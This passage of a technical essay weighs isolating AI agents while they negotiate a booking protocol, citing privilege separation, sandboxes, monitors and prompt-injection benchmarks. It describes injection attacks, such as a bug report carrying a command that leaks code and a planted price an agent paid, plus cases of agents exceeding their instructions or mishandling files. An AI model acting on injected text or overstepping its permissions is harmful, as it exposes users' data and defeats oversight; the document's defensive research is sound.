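2. A separate process, the monitor, keeps the privileges. The unprivileged process can ask it to do a few specific things, such as checking a password.
3. The monitor keeps a table of the requests it will accept at each stage of the login. It accepts some of them only once, and shuts down if it receives a forbidden one.
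4. When the user logs in, the unprivileged process hands over its state and exits. The monitor starts a new process that has that user's rights and no others.

The monitor never shares the server's private key, so the unprivileged process can request a signature but can't see the key used to make it. A gateway that attaches an agent's credentials to approved requests likewise keeps those credentials hidden from the agent.

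The split limited the damage from several serious flaws already known in OpenSSH, and from others that were unknown when the developers designed it. About two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, now ran without privileges. The developers changed only about 2% of the existing lines and added about 3,000 new ones. An average login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, a difference within the variation between runs. OpenSSH later made the split its default.

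Handing over the state was the hardest part, because the new process had to continue an encrypted conversation exactly where the old one stopped. Agents have an easier task, because the one making the booking needs only the approved document and routine. If that agent can't understand the document without seeing the negotiation, the document is incomplete and should have failed the review.

### Precedents in network security

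Office networks also restrict new devices to a single kind of traffic. IEEE's *802.1X*, a standard for controlling access to local networks, divides each connection point into an uncontrolled port and a controlled port. A new laptop can use the uncontrolled port only to prove its identity and set up encryption keys. The controlled port, which carries all other traffic, opens after the laptop and the network have authenticated each other. This is similar to keeping the channel to the hotel open while blocking access to the travel company's data.

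Early versions of the standard checked identity only when a device joined. An attacker who physically inserted a second device between an approved computer and the network could then use the open port. The current standard can protect later traffic with keys set up during the identity check. Agents similarly need every message in the execution phase to carry proof that it belongs to the approved agreement. A valid token and the right document hash would together provide this proof.

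TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, lets a client shorten the opening phase to save time, but data sent this way has weaker protection. In a full TLS 1.3 handshake, the client waits for one round trip before it sends a request. If the client and server share a key from an earlier connection, the client may skip that wait by sending "early data" in its first message. In *RFC 9846*, the current TLS 1.3 standard, Rescorla warns that someone who later steals a key may be able to decrypt early data, and that an attacker who copies the message may be able to make the server process it again on another connection.

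Trail of Bits' *What Application Developers Need To Know About TLS Early Data (0RTT)* (2019) suggests accepting early data only for requests that are safe to repeat, and requiring the full handshake for everything else. The Lisbon hotel could do the same with returning travel agents. An agent that cites a previously approved document could immediately ask which rooms are free, but would have to complete the identity check before booking one. This saves more time than in TLS because negotiating with a language model takes much longer than a network round trip.

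### Where the comparison with agents fails

All three precedents depend on programs that read fixed formats. An attacker can take over an SSH server by sending it messages only if the server has a programming error, which developers can fix once they find it. A language model reads free-form text, so an attacker may need only a persuasive sentence, and developers have no single faulty line of code to correct.

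A program can check whether a password is correct, but whether a booking protocol is fair, complete and harmless is a matter of judgement. An agent will therefore sometimes get access to tools and data when it shouldn't.

After logging in, an SSH user may run any command that the user's account allows, and the server no longer has to protect the account from its owner. An agreement between agents does not give the travel agent a similar right to the hotel's data. The travel agent remains an outsider throughout the execution phase, and its messages remain untrusted.

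The precedents are therefore good evidence that software can change its privileges between phases reliably and with little overhead, but weak evidence that the checks will detect a harmful agreement. An owner can make agents more like these older systems by letting the tested routine handle execution-phase messages, at least until one arrives that it can't handle.

### Renegotiation

The agreed format will eventually fail. The hotel might introduce a city tax that the format has no field for, or a traveller might want two rooms when the format allows only one. The agents then need to negotiate again, and by then the travel agent's model may have read the price limit and the calendar.

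TLS 1.3 does not allow renegotiation within a connection. If a client sends a new opening message after the handshake, the server has to end the connection. Agents should follow a similar rule and never change the format while they have access to data. Since taking tools away does not erase what the running agent has already read, a safer procedure uses a different agent:

1. The harness holds the unexpected message before any model with private data reads it.
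2. It pauses the booking and suspends access to tools and data.
3. It starts a new isolated agent with the old document and a short description of the problem.
4. The two sides negotiate a new document, which goes through every check and gets a new hash.
5. A fresh agent resumes the booking from a record that the harness has kept.

The description of the problem can itself leak data. An error message that includes the failed request might contain the guest's name, so the harness should pass on only the field's name and the error type.

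In DelftClaw, if a new protocol fails its worked examples, the agents go back to plain messages so that the conversation can continue. This is sensible for keeping a network running, but it would expose an agent with private data to open language just when something has gone wrong. The Lisbon agents should return to isolation instead.

A hostile hotel agent could cause failures on purpose, so the harness should allow perhaps two renegotiations per booking before passing the case to a person. It should also distinguish renegotiation from ordinary questions. If the document already lists "single" and "double" as room types, asking which one the traveller wants doesn't change the agreement and needs no new check.

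### Designs that remove access after setup

Some coding agents use the opposite order, in which access is available first and then restricted. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how Codex runs a task on OpenAI's servers. A setup script, which the developer can supply, first installs the software the task needs. It has internet access and can use secrets such as passwords. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work with internet access off by default.

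The order makes sense because the setup script is ordinary code from a trusted source, while the agent will read text from strangers. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a reported bug. The bug report contains a command that sends details of the user's latest code change to an attacker's server. The agent could run this command, but it would leak the details only if the agent had internet access.

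Codex removes access before the model reads untrusted text, while the Lisbon agents would read untrusted text before they get access. Both orders follow from least privilege. The Lisbon agents can't copy Codex exactly, because they have to deal with a stranger and use private data during the same execution phase, but they could borrow part of its design. Before the hotel agent starts the execution phase, a setup script could copy the free rooms and prices for the requested dates into its sandbox and then disconnect from the database. The agent could quote from this copy without having access to the guest records. The copy would go out of date if another guest booked a room, so the reservation service would still have to confirm availability at the end.

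Removing a secret protects it only if the setup script has not left a copy. Codex can keep a prepared environment for up to 12 hours and reuse it for later tasks, and business customers share these stored environments among users. A script that wrote a password to a file could therefore expose it to several later agents. Ordinary environment variables stay available to the agent throughout the task, so a password stored as a variable instead of a secret has no protection.

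In its newer tools for developers who build their own agents, OpenAI recommends keeping the real values of secrets outside the sandbox. For services run by other companies, it suggests a credential broker, which does the same job as the network gateway in Strands Box. Because no secret enters the sandbox, none has to be removed when the agents return to isolation.

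## What agents do worse without tools and data

The checks run before the agents regain access can reject a bad agreement, but they can't supply knowledge that neither agent had when writing the agreement. If the owner's description of the reservation system leaves something out, an isolated hotel agent either has to guess or never notices the gap.

No one seems to have measured how much worse agents negotiate a format when they lose access to tools and data only during the negotiation. The nearest evidence comes from agents that bargain with access to their files, groups in which each agent sees part of a problem, and security tests that remove tools for a whole task. This evidence suggests that isolation does little harm when the task is predictable and the description is good, but a lot when the next step depends on what a tool returns.

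### Records that differ from their description

Suppose the Lisbon hotel's description states that rates are in euros, per night and before tax, but the real records are less consistent. Rooms under renovation have an empty rate field, which a carelessly written routine could read as zero. The top-floor apartment has a weekly rate, and a former manager entered some group rates per person. An agent with read access could look at twenty records, notice the mixed units and propose a field for the charging unit, which an isolated agent would have no reason to do.

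Testing the routine on invented bookings may not help, because whoever invents them probably works from the same description and would also leave out weekly rates and empty fields.

The travel agent has a similar problem with dates. If the traveller's flight lands at 00:40 on 4 March, the booking has to start on the night of 3 March. An agent that had seen the calendar might ask whether "arrival date" means the day the guest walks in or the first night of the stay. Without the calendar, both agents may assume the field's meaning is obvious.

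Models sometimes treat information they can't see as if it didn't exist. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two agents had to work out which of two writers had won more awards. One agent's text listed three awards for the first writer and none for the second, whose four awards appeared only in the other agent's text. In free conversation, that agent named the wrong writer without asking its partner anything. When rules required it to begin with a question, it learned of the four awards and answered correctly. This is a single case, but an isolated hotel agent could make the same mistake by assuming that a problem missing from its description is also missing from the database.

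Agents can learn some facts about a system only by using it. In WeClawArena, a benchmark in which agents with different owners carry out joint tasks, one agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 refused to use a forged approval number for a trip and collected fresh consent from the travellers. It then submitted the booking with the approval field empty, and the booking went through. The hotel's description might state that every booking carries an approval number, and an agent would discover that the system accepts a blank only by trying to book without one.

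### Proposals that nobody can try

An isolated agent may also promise something its tools can't deliver. Suppose the travel agent asks the hotel agent to hold a room for 24 hours while the traveller decides. The hotel agent agrees because its description of the system lists holds as a feature, but the reservation service releases held rooms after 30 minutes. A connected agent could have requested a 24-hour hold on a test booking and read the error message. The isolated agent finds out about the limit in the execution phase, perhaps after the traveller has turned down another hotel.

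The travel agent can also overpromise. It might agree to pay a deposit within a minute of confirmation, even though its company's payment tool holds each payment until a manager approves it.

A test of the routine alone would miss both errors. The hotel's routine could produce a well-formed message confirming a 24-hour hold, because the fault is in a service that the test doesn't include. The owner would have to test the routine against a working copy of the reservation service.

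A plan can change a lot once results arrive, as an example in *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) shows. In their system, a model plans its tool calls in advance, then reviews the results at set points. They asked the system to inspect a computer, including checking its version of the operating system's kernel for known security flaws. It could not search for those flaws until it knew which version was installed. The first plan had a single step, the model added the missing steps over three reviews, and the system finished after ten operations.

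KAIJU can repair a plan this way because one owner controls the whole task. The Lisbon agents can't add a step to a protocol document without telling the other company, because that company has already built a routine for the document.

Access to tools and data doesn't prevent every error of this kind. In one of MASBench's games, an agent carrying sand read a teammate's message saying that a warehouse had room for the load. When the agent arrived, its up-to-date view showed no space for sand. It decided that the display was lagging, trusted the older message and failed to unload. A hotel agent that can see its inventory could likewise believe the other agent over its own database.

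### Bargaining without private facts

Agents that negotiated the price in isolation wouldn't know their own limits. The hotel agent might accept €140, below its €150 minimum, or turn down €160, and the travel agent might agree to €195, above its €180 limit. They could make every price subject to later approval, but they would still have to do the real bargaining once they got their data back.

WeClawArena shows how much private information realistic bargaining uses. Wang and colleagues built 24 bargaining tasks, each with a buyer, a seller and an approver. The buyer's agent reads a purchase request and a budget ledger. The seller's agent reads the inventory, a price book and the sales policy, and the approver's agent reads the purchase approval rules. A deal counts only if all sides' records agree on the item, quantity, price and approval number. In the 20 travel tasks, a traveller's agent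 negotiates with a hotel's agent and gets any approval or consent the trip requires before confirming the booking.

Each task has one ordinary version and four versions with an attack. The first two columns below cover all five versions. The last column covers only the ordinary versions of all 124 tasks in the benchmark, some of which are in other areas, such as software and clinical work.

| Model | Bargaining | Travel | All areas, no attack |
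|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.3% | 83.0% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3% | 58.0% | 48.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.5% | 58.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.5% | 46.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25.8% | 47.0% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.0% | 26.0% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.7% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.2% | 11.0% | 20.2% |

Every agent had its tools and files, so these scores don't measure how much isolation hurts performance. Wang and colleagues designed the tasks so that the prompt alone is never enough, which means an agent without access would always fail. But access is far from sufficient, since the best model failed more than a third of the tasks even without an attacker.

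Access to data also exposes an agent to false data. In one bargaining session, a buyer's agent running on Kimi K2 Thinking picked up a price that an attacker had planted and made the purchase at exactly that price.

### When each agent sees part of the picture

MASBench tests cooperation among agents that can't see one another's information. It has three kinds of task:

- In the reasoning tasks, two agents each hold part of the evidence needed to answer a question.
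- In the scheduling tasks, five agents with private calendars have to find a 20-minute slot that suits everyone.
- In the games, four to eight agents collect resources on a map, and each sees only the area around it.

Scheduling is the closest to a negotiation. Chu and colleagues ran 200 scheduling problems in three ways. In the first, the agents talked freely. In the second, each agent also had a memory, which held a prepared list of its free times and a record of the slots already proposed or rejected. In the third, the agents also followed a fixed procedure: they compared general availability, proposed slots and then voted. The table gives the share of problems they solved:

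| Model | Free conversation | With memory | With memory and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 40.0% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 38.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.0% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.0% | 2.0% | 42.0% |

In one failed run with memory but no procedure, the group found a slot that suited all five calendars. Four agents voted yes, and the fifth replied with only the day and time. The agent leading the discussion didn't count that as a vote, and the meeting never took place. With the voting procedure, the same group settled on that slot in the third round.

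This is good evidence that agents benefit from agreeing how to communicate before they discuss substance, which is the purpose of a coordination phase. It is weaker evidence that isolated agents could reach such an agreement themselves, because the researchers wrote the procedure knowing what the calendars looked like and what a solution required. Two isolated agents would have to devise their own from descriptions. The models were also small or inexpensive, and stronger models might need less help.

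The benchmark has no comparison in which every agent sees everything, so it doesn't show how much the missing information lowered scores. The closest comparison is in the games, which Chu and colleagues also ran without messages between agents. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 50.1 out of 100 with a memory but no messages, and 60.1 when agents could also choose whom to write to and used a fixed message format. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which played worse, gained less from the same change, rising from 25.8 to 30.4.

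### What removing tools costs in security tests

Security researchers have measured what agents lose when a defence removes tools for a whole task, rather than only for an opening phase. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, with 629 combinations of a task and an attack. One defence tested was a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model picks the tools that the user's request seems to need, and the harness removes the rest. An agent asked to summarise recent emails keeps the tool for reading email and loses the one for sending it.

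With the filter, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases, compared with 47.7% in the main test, which had no defence. Agents under attack also completed more of their real tasks with the filter (56.3% compared with 50.0%), presumably because fewer of them did the attacker's work instead.

Later tests disagree about what the filter costs when nobody is attacking:

- *NOMOS* (2026) found a large loss. Task success fell from 79.2% to 58.3% because the filter removed tools that the tasks needed. The test covered 48 runs, so the difference amounts to ten extra failures.
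- *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports 68.0% with the filter. The paper's own defence scored 79.4%, which it describes as a 2% drop, so the undefended agent must have scored about 81%. On that reckoning the filter cost about 13 percentage points.
- *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) found no loss, with 69.7% for the filter and 67.1% without it. With 76 tasks, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate loss.
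- *VeriGrey* (2026) added the filter to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and saw no significant drop. The agent always produced a patch with or without the filter, but producing a patch is a lower standard than producing a correct one.

On these mostly predictable tasks, agents therefore lose between zero and about 20 points, probably depending on how well the model guesses which tools it will need.

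CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and other researchers published in 2025, turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted data, and then controls which data may reach which tool. An injected instruction can't add a step, because the steps are already set. According to Guerin and Guerin, CaMeL provides provable guarantees for 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, which suggests that a plan written in advance can be enough for most of them.

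### Steps that depend on a tool's answer

AgentDojo is an easy test for defences that plan ahead. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan after seeing a result. When asked to pay a bill stored in a file, for example, the agent can predict before it starts that it will have to read the file and then send the money.

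Li and colleagues wrote 60 new tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require the agent to replan. An average task takes about seven steps across three applications. With no attacker present, agents completed the following shares:

| Model | No defence | Tool filter | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 1.7% | 0% |
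| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 1.7% | 0% |

A purchase shows why the scores collapse. The user asks the agent to buy something, and the filter keeps the shopping tools but removes the email tool because the user didn't mention email. At checkout, the shop emails the user a one-time code, which the agent can't read. CaMeL also fails, because it writes its program before the shop asks for the code and so includes no step for fetching it. A more capable model can't solve either problem, because the tool or the step is still missing.

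Like CaMeL's program, an agreement that two agents reach in isolation is set before they see the data. Suppose the hotel's reservation service replies that a festival has raised the minimum stay to four nights. If the agreed format has only "available" and "full", the hotel agent can't pass this on. It will probably send "full", and the traveller, who might have stayed a fourth night, will look elsewhere.

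The loss from isolation during coordination is still probably smaller than AgentDyn's results suggest. The Lisbon agents get their tools back afterwards, and they can renegotiate if the format fails. Every AgentDyn task is also designed to require replanning. If only 6 in 97 real tasks required it, a defence that failed all of those and no others would lower task success by about six percentage points. Li and colleagues argue that real work requires replanning much more often than AgentDojo does, which seems right for travel, where prices and availability change by the hour.

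Agents complete more tasks under defences that let the plan change. DRIFT, which starts with a plan but checks departures from it instead of forbidding them, completed 30% of the tasks with GPT-4o, 33% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 37% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li also led the work on DRIFT, so the comparison isn't independent. Even with DRIFT, completion rates were 15 to 27 percentage points lower than with no defence.

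The newer models gained little security in return. Without a defence, AgentDyn's standard attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9% of cases and against GPT-5.1 in 5.0%. Li and colleagues caution that these attacks are weak against recent models, and a determined attacker would do better. Still, an owner who used the tool filter with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tasks like these would lose all of its useful work to stop an attack that rarely succeeded.

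### Evidence for planning separately from acting

Some results favour keeping planning and action apart. An agent that does everything in one conversation accumulates tool results, failed attempts and error messages, and has to reread them at each step. Sompalle (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, compared a single GPT-4o agent with two designs that divide the work. One had a planner and an executor with a shared memory, and the other kept the planner, executor and memory fully separate. Each design attempted 15 tasks at each of six levels of distraction, ranging from 6 to 25 distractors.

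As the distractors increased, the single agent's running time rose from 71 to 231 seconds, while the fully separate design's rose from 189 to 260 seconds. Sompalle concludes that separation keeps agents more stable under heavy load. But the single agent was still faster with the most distractors, and all three designs completed every task.

When there was little distraction, however, the single agent scored higher than the fully separate design on all five quality measures. It scored 8.08 against 7.12 out of 10 for filling in tool arguments correctly and 7.80 against 6.94 for choosing suitable tools. On the other three measures the gap was below 0.3. Sompalle attributes the difference to GPT-4o using the record of its own tool calls as working notes. An isolated negotiator has no such record, so this result is slight evidence against isolation. Neither finding is firm, because the study used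 only one model and 15 tasks per setting.

Planning in advance also saved KAIJU time on the computer inspection. KAIJU took 41.8 seconds and four model calls, while an agent that chose its tools as it went took 64.5 seconds and nine calls. On simple questions, however, planning first made KAIJU slower. In the GrantBox tests, planning first also made three of four models harder to hijack.

Unlike isolated negotiators, these planners knew exactly which tools they would have, and results came back soon enough for the system to correct a poor plan. The evidence supports giving agents a separate period to plan, but it doesn't show that they plan better without access to their own data.

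### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have removed agents' access to tools and data only during the negotiation and compared them with agents that kept it. WeClawArena's agents always had their tools, and AgentDojo's filter applies to the whole task. Terrarium offers different tools in each phase, but its experiments didn't test how much the restriction hurt performance.

A direct test could use simulated hotels and travel companies, each with a database, a working reservation service and a written description of both. Some of the hotels would have oddities that the description omits, such as weekly rates or short holds. Pairs of agents would negotiate a protocol document under one of three conditions:

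1. Both agents have full access to their own tools and data.
2. Both are isolated and have only the descriptions.
3. Both are isolated and have the descriptions plus some invented sample records.

In every condition, fresh agents would then receive the finished document, without the conversation, and use it to make the same 20 bookings with normal access to tools and data. Any difference between the conditions would come from the quality of the agreement. The researchers would measure how many bookings had the right room, dates and total price, how often the agents had to renegotiate, and how much private data appeared in the transcripts.

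They should report ordinary and odd bookings separately, because the overall loss depends on the mix:

overall loss = *q* × (loss on odd bookings) + (1 − *q*) × (loss on ordinary bookings)

Here *q* is the share of bookings that involve something the description omits. If *q* is 10%, and isolation lowers success on those bookings by 50 percentage points and has no effect on the rest, overall success falls by 5 points. The drop might be zero for a hotel with tidy records and far larger for one with many exceptions.

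The experiment would have to be fairly large. Bookings made under the same agreement tend to succeed or fail together, so the researchers should count agreements instead of bookings. If 90% of agreements worked under full access, the researchers would need about 200 agreements per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, and about 700 to detect a fall to 85%.

In some runs, one agent should be hostile and try to extract private data or insert a harmful field. Owners could then compare the bookings lost to isolation with the leaks it prevents. Much of the software already exists. Terrarium can change an agent's tools between phases, and WeClawArena's travel tasks include private records and a way to check the final booking.

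## The cost in time, money and human attention

Owners who isolate their agents during negotiation pay for the sandbox, the checks and any person who reviews the result, even if the agents agree on as good a format as connected agents would. The agreed format then saves money each time the agents use it, because routines replace calls to a language model. Whether owners can afford the precaution depends mainly on how often the agents use the format and whether a person has to approve the format.

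### When a protocol pays for itself

A simple model needs four quantities:

- *S* is the cost of negotiating a protocol and writing the routines for it.
- *V* is the added cost of isolation and checking.
- *c* is the cost of one exchange in ordinary language.
- *r* is the cost of one exchange that routines handle.

Each use of the protocol saves *c* − *r*, so the protocol pays for itself after this many exchanges:

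break-even point = (*S* + *V*) / (*c* − *r*)

Marro and colleagues report that it cost $0.043 in model fees for two agents in Agora to negotiate a weather format and write the routines for it, while an average exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020. These figures are from 2024, when GPT-4o cost $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that model providers bill for). A routine costs almost nothing to run, so *r* is close to zero.

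| Case | *V* | Break-even point | Saves money from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No isolation | $0 | 2.15 | The 3rd exchange |
| Isolation forces a second full attempt | $0.043 | 4.3 | The 5th exchange |
| One person reviews the agreement | $5 (assumed) | 252 | The 253rd exchange |
| Each company has its own reviewer | $10 (assumed) | 502 | The 503rd exchange |

Ten minutes of human review at $30 an hour costs $5. This is more than a hundred times what the models cost, so the review adds far more to the total cost than the isolation does.

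Cheaper models make this imbalance worse. If model prices fell to a tenth of their 2024 level, *S* and *c* would fall together, so without a review the protocol would still pay for itself on the third exchange. With a $5 review, it would take about 2,500 exchanges to do so, because each would save only a fifth of a cent.

The table also assumes that both sides write routines. If one side keeps using its model and *r* is $0.010, every break-even point roughly doubles.

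### The 100-agent network

In Agora's larger demonstration, where agents reused formats heavily, 1,000 requests cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 when the agents used only ordinary language. Negotiation accounted for 6% of the $7.67, and writing the routines for 17%. If isolation had doubled both costs, the total would have risen to about $9.43, still about a quarter of the cost of using only ordinary language.

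The agents spent another 22% of the total checking whether an existing protocol suited their task. If an owner also vetted every protocol an agent found this way, that cost might double too, for a total of about $11.12.

The network saved $28.56 in total, so paying for six human reviews at $5 each would have turned the saving into a loss.

### Why one-off meetings are different

The network was a favourable case because its agents shared finished protocols and negotiated only after repeated requests, when reuse was likely. The researchers also had a few assistants send most of the requests, while some sent only one.

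The Lisbon booking might take four exchanges: availability, a quote, a counter-offer and a confirmation. At 2024 prices, a protocol would save $0.08 on them. That would cover the $0.043 for one negotiation but not the $0.086 for two, and it would recover almost none of the $5 for a review. The two companies would need 64 such bookings to recover the cost of one review. A large travel company might make that many bookings at one hotel in a year, but a small agency probably wouldn't.

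Staying in ordinary language is therefore cheaper for a single booking, but then a model with access to private data has to read everything the counterpart writes. The break-even formula leaves out the harm that isolation and checking prevent. If a leak would cost the hotel $5,000, a $5 review is worth paying for when it prevents at least one leak in every 1,000 negotiations. No one seems to have measured how many leaks such reviews prevent.

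### Starting a sandbox

Isolation adds little delay if the owner has prepared the sandbox in advance. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, list approximate start-up times for their own sandbox and several common alternatives:

| Sandbox | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock, which restricts an ordinary Linux process | 6 ms |
| firejail or bubblewrap, which also restrict a process | 30 ms |
| Firecracker, a small virtual machine | 100 ms |
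| gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the program and the computer | 200 ms |
| Docker, a common container system | 300 ms |

Loading software into the sandbox can take much longer. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container whose software was not yet on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack one layer of data-analysis packages. A sandbox restored from a snapshot, a saved copy with a package already in memory, was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

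These delays add up when an agent runs code often. Across 1,084 tasks from three data-analysis benchmarks, start-up took 1.23 of the 4.40 hours of sandbox use, or about four seconds per task. Learned snapshots, which the researchers chose by studying what earlier code had needed, cut this to 0.14 hours. The 4.40 hours exclude the time the model took to write the code, so start-up would be a smaller share of total task time.

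An agent that negotiates a message format needs no data-analysis packages, so its sandbox should start quickly. Each Lisbon company might need three sandboxes, for the negotiation, for testing the routine and for the agent that makes the booking. At 0.3 seconds each, they would add less than a second in total. If all three had to download software as slowly as the container in that test, they would add 52 seconds.

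### Checking each action

Fixed rules are also fast. *AgentWall* (2026), which describes a policy layer for agents on personal computers, reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision, though from only nine test calls. *ActPlane* (2026) measured rules enforced by the operating system. With 32 rules, replaying a series of agent actions took 1.9% longer and a heavier programming job took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. A single model turn takes 2 to 10 seconds, so users would be unlikely to notice either delay.

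Checks that call a language model take much longer:

| System | Added time |
|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry | 1.2 seconds per call to the judging model |
| Safety Sentry | 1.57 seconds per step, when the agent itself takes 3.75 |
| PolicyGuard | 13 to 45 seconds per task, depending on the model |
| PolicyGuide | Tasks take about 5.5 times as long |

The delay depends on how often the system consults a model. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), fixed checks settle most decisions and the model judges only the remaining 3.1%, so the average delay is 0.07 seconds per task. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) has a model review every step, and *PolicyGuide* (2026) has one check the state of the whole workflow as the conversation proceeds. Using a smaller model can also reduce the delay. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), switching to one cut the typical delay for an approved action from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds.

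During coordination, the agent may only send messages to its counterpart, a rule simple enough to enforce without a model. A model could review the finished agreement once, which might add a few seconds to the negotiation.

Writing a new policy for every task is slower still. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote detailed rules from each user's request before the agent began. On a benchmark of long office and programming tasks, writing the rules took 148 seconds on average. Checking a call against the fixed rules took under a millisecond, plus 15 to 45 milliseconds to intercept and log it. Each refusal added another 7 to 11 seconds while the agent tried something else. The average task took 679 seconds with the system and 548 without it, an increase of 24%.

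An owner can avoid most of this during coordination by writing one policy in advance and using it for every counterpart. The execution phase may need rules specific to the booking. Sapien's policy writer receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so that no outsider can influence the rules. Having it derive the booking rules from the protocol document, which the counterpart helped write, would remove that protection.

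### Waiting for a person

A short human check can cost little. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people who worked alongside a web-browsing agent spent 23.9 seconds intervening per standard task, while the agent ran for 93.1 seconds. At $30 an hour, 24 seconds of a person's time costs about $0.20, and a protocol with a review that short would start saving money at the 13th exchange.

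But these people were already at their screens, correcting a task they understood. A reviewer who has to read an unfamiliar protocol document needs longer and may not be available when the agents finish. If the Lisbon agents agree on a format at two in the morning, a ten-minute review could delay the booking until the hotel's office opens.

### Approval fatigue

People also review each request less carefully as the number of requests grows, a tendency called approval fatigue. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for approval before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

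Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, which could reflect the fact that most requests are harmless. During a coding session, the vendor running the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

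The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users. Boredom with a paid study could also explain part of the decline. Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even a much higher rate among real users would still leave many dangerous commands approved.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of real incidents in which agents mishandled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

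Anthropic reports that experienced users approve agents' actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agents more often. Relying on interruption works only if someone is watching and can recognise a mistake in time, which is unlikely when two companies' agents negotiate unattended.

### How a firm sandbox saves time

A sandbox can save time by making many permission prompts unnecessary. If the operating system prevents an agent from working outside its folder or contacting unknown addresses, the user doesn't have to approve each command that stays within those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

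At that rate, a session that would have had 100 prompts has 16. If each prompt takes ten seconds to answer, the user saves 14 minutes, and the agent stops less often when the user is away. The user may also read the 16 prompts more carefully. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot use the same approach, but warns that it works only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

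The effect on finished work is less certain. Anthropic found that teams using its automatic classifier submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This suggests that interruptions slow teams down, but the classifier is not a sandbox, and the teams that adopted it may already have been more productive. In an earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

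Sandboxes need maintenance too, because the owner has to configure each new capability. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes for coding agents on 23 tests of what an agent could do inside them. Two passed 19 tests, and the other three passed 12. The missing capabilities are a serious drawback for programming but a smaller one for negotiating a message format, because an agent that only exchanges messages needs few of them.

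An isolated negotiation should need no approval prompts until it ends, when a reviewer would judge the whole agreement. People seem to consider whole plans more carefully than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably reject plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they are concerned about safety. Even so, one decision per agreement is easier to take seriously than a hundred decisions about commands. Careful review becomes harder if the hotel deals with many new counterparts, since fifty agreements a day at ten minutes each would take one person more than eight hours.

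## Ways to restrict access and keep agents useful

The Lisbon hotel has options between connecting its agent to everything and giving it only a written description. It can show the agent a reduced version of its data, or grant real access a little at a time. Both approaches restore some of the knowledge that an isolated agent lacks, along with some of the risk. Most of the tests described here measured agents already doing a task, so they are indirect evidence about agents still agreeing on a format.

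### Schemas and invented records

A database schema lists the fields in each table, their types and their permitted values, but contains no guest records. If the hotel agent has the schema, it can see that the rate field may be empty and ask the travel agent how to report a missing price. But if the schema only defines a rate as a number, the hotel agent won't discover that the top-floor apartment is priced by the week. Invented records can fill that gap, as long as whoever writes them copies the oddities of the real ones.

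Interface descriptions often leave out business rules that human developers would already know. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, point out that agents have to infer these rules, often by trial and error. They suggest adding plain-text notes to each operation, or running a service that answers agents' questions about it. With such a service, an isolated hotel agent could ask its own company how long a room hold lasts without being able to place one.

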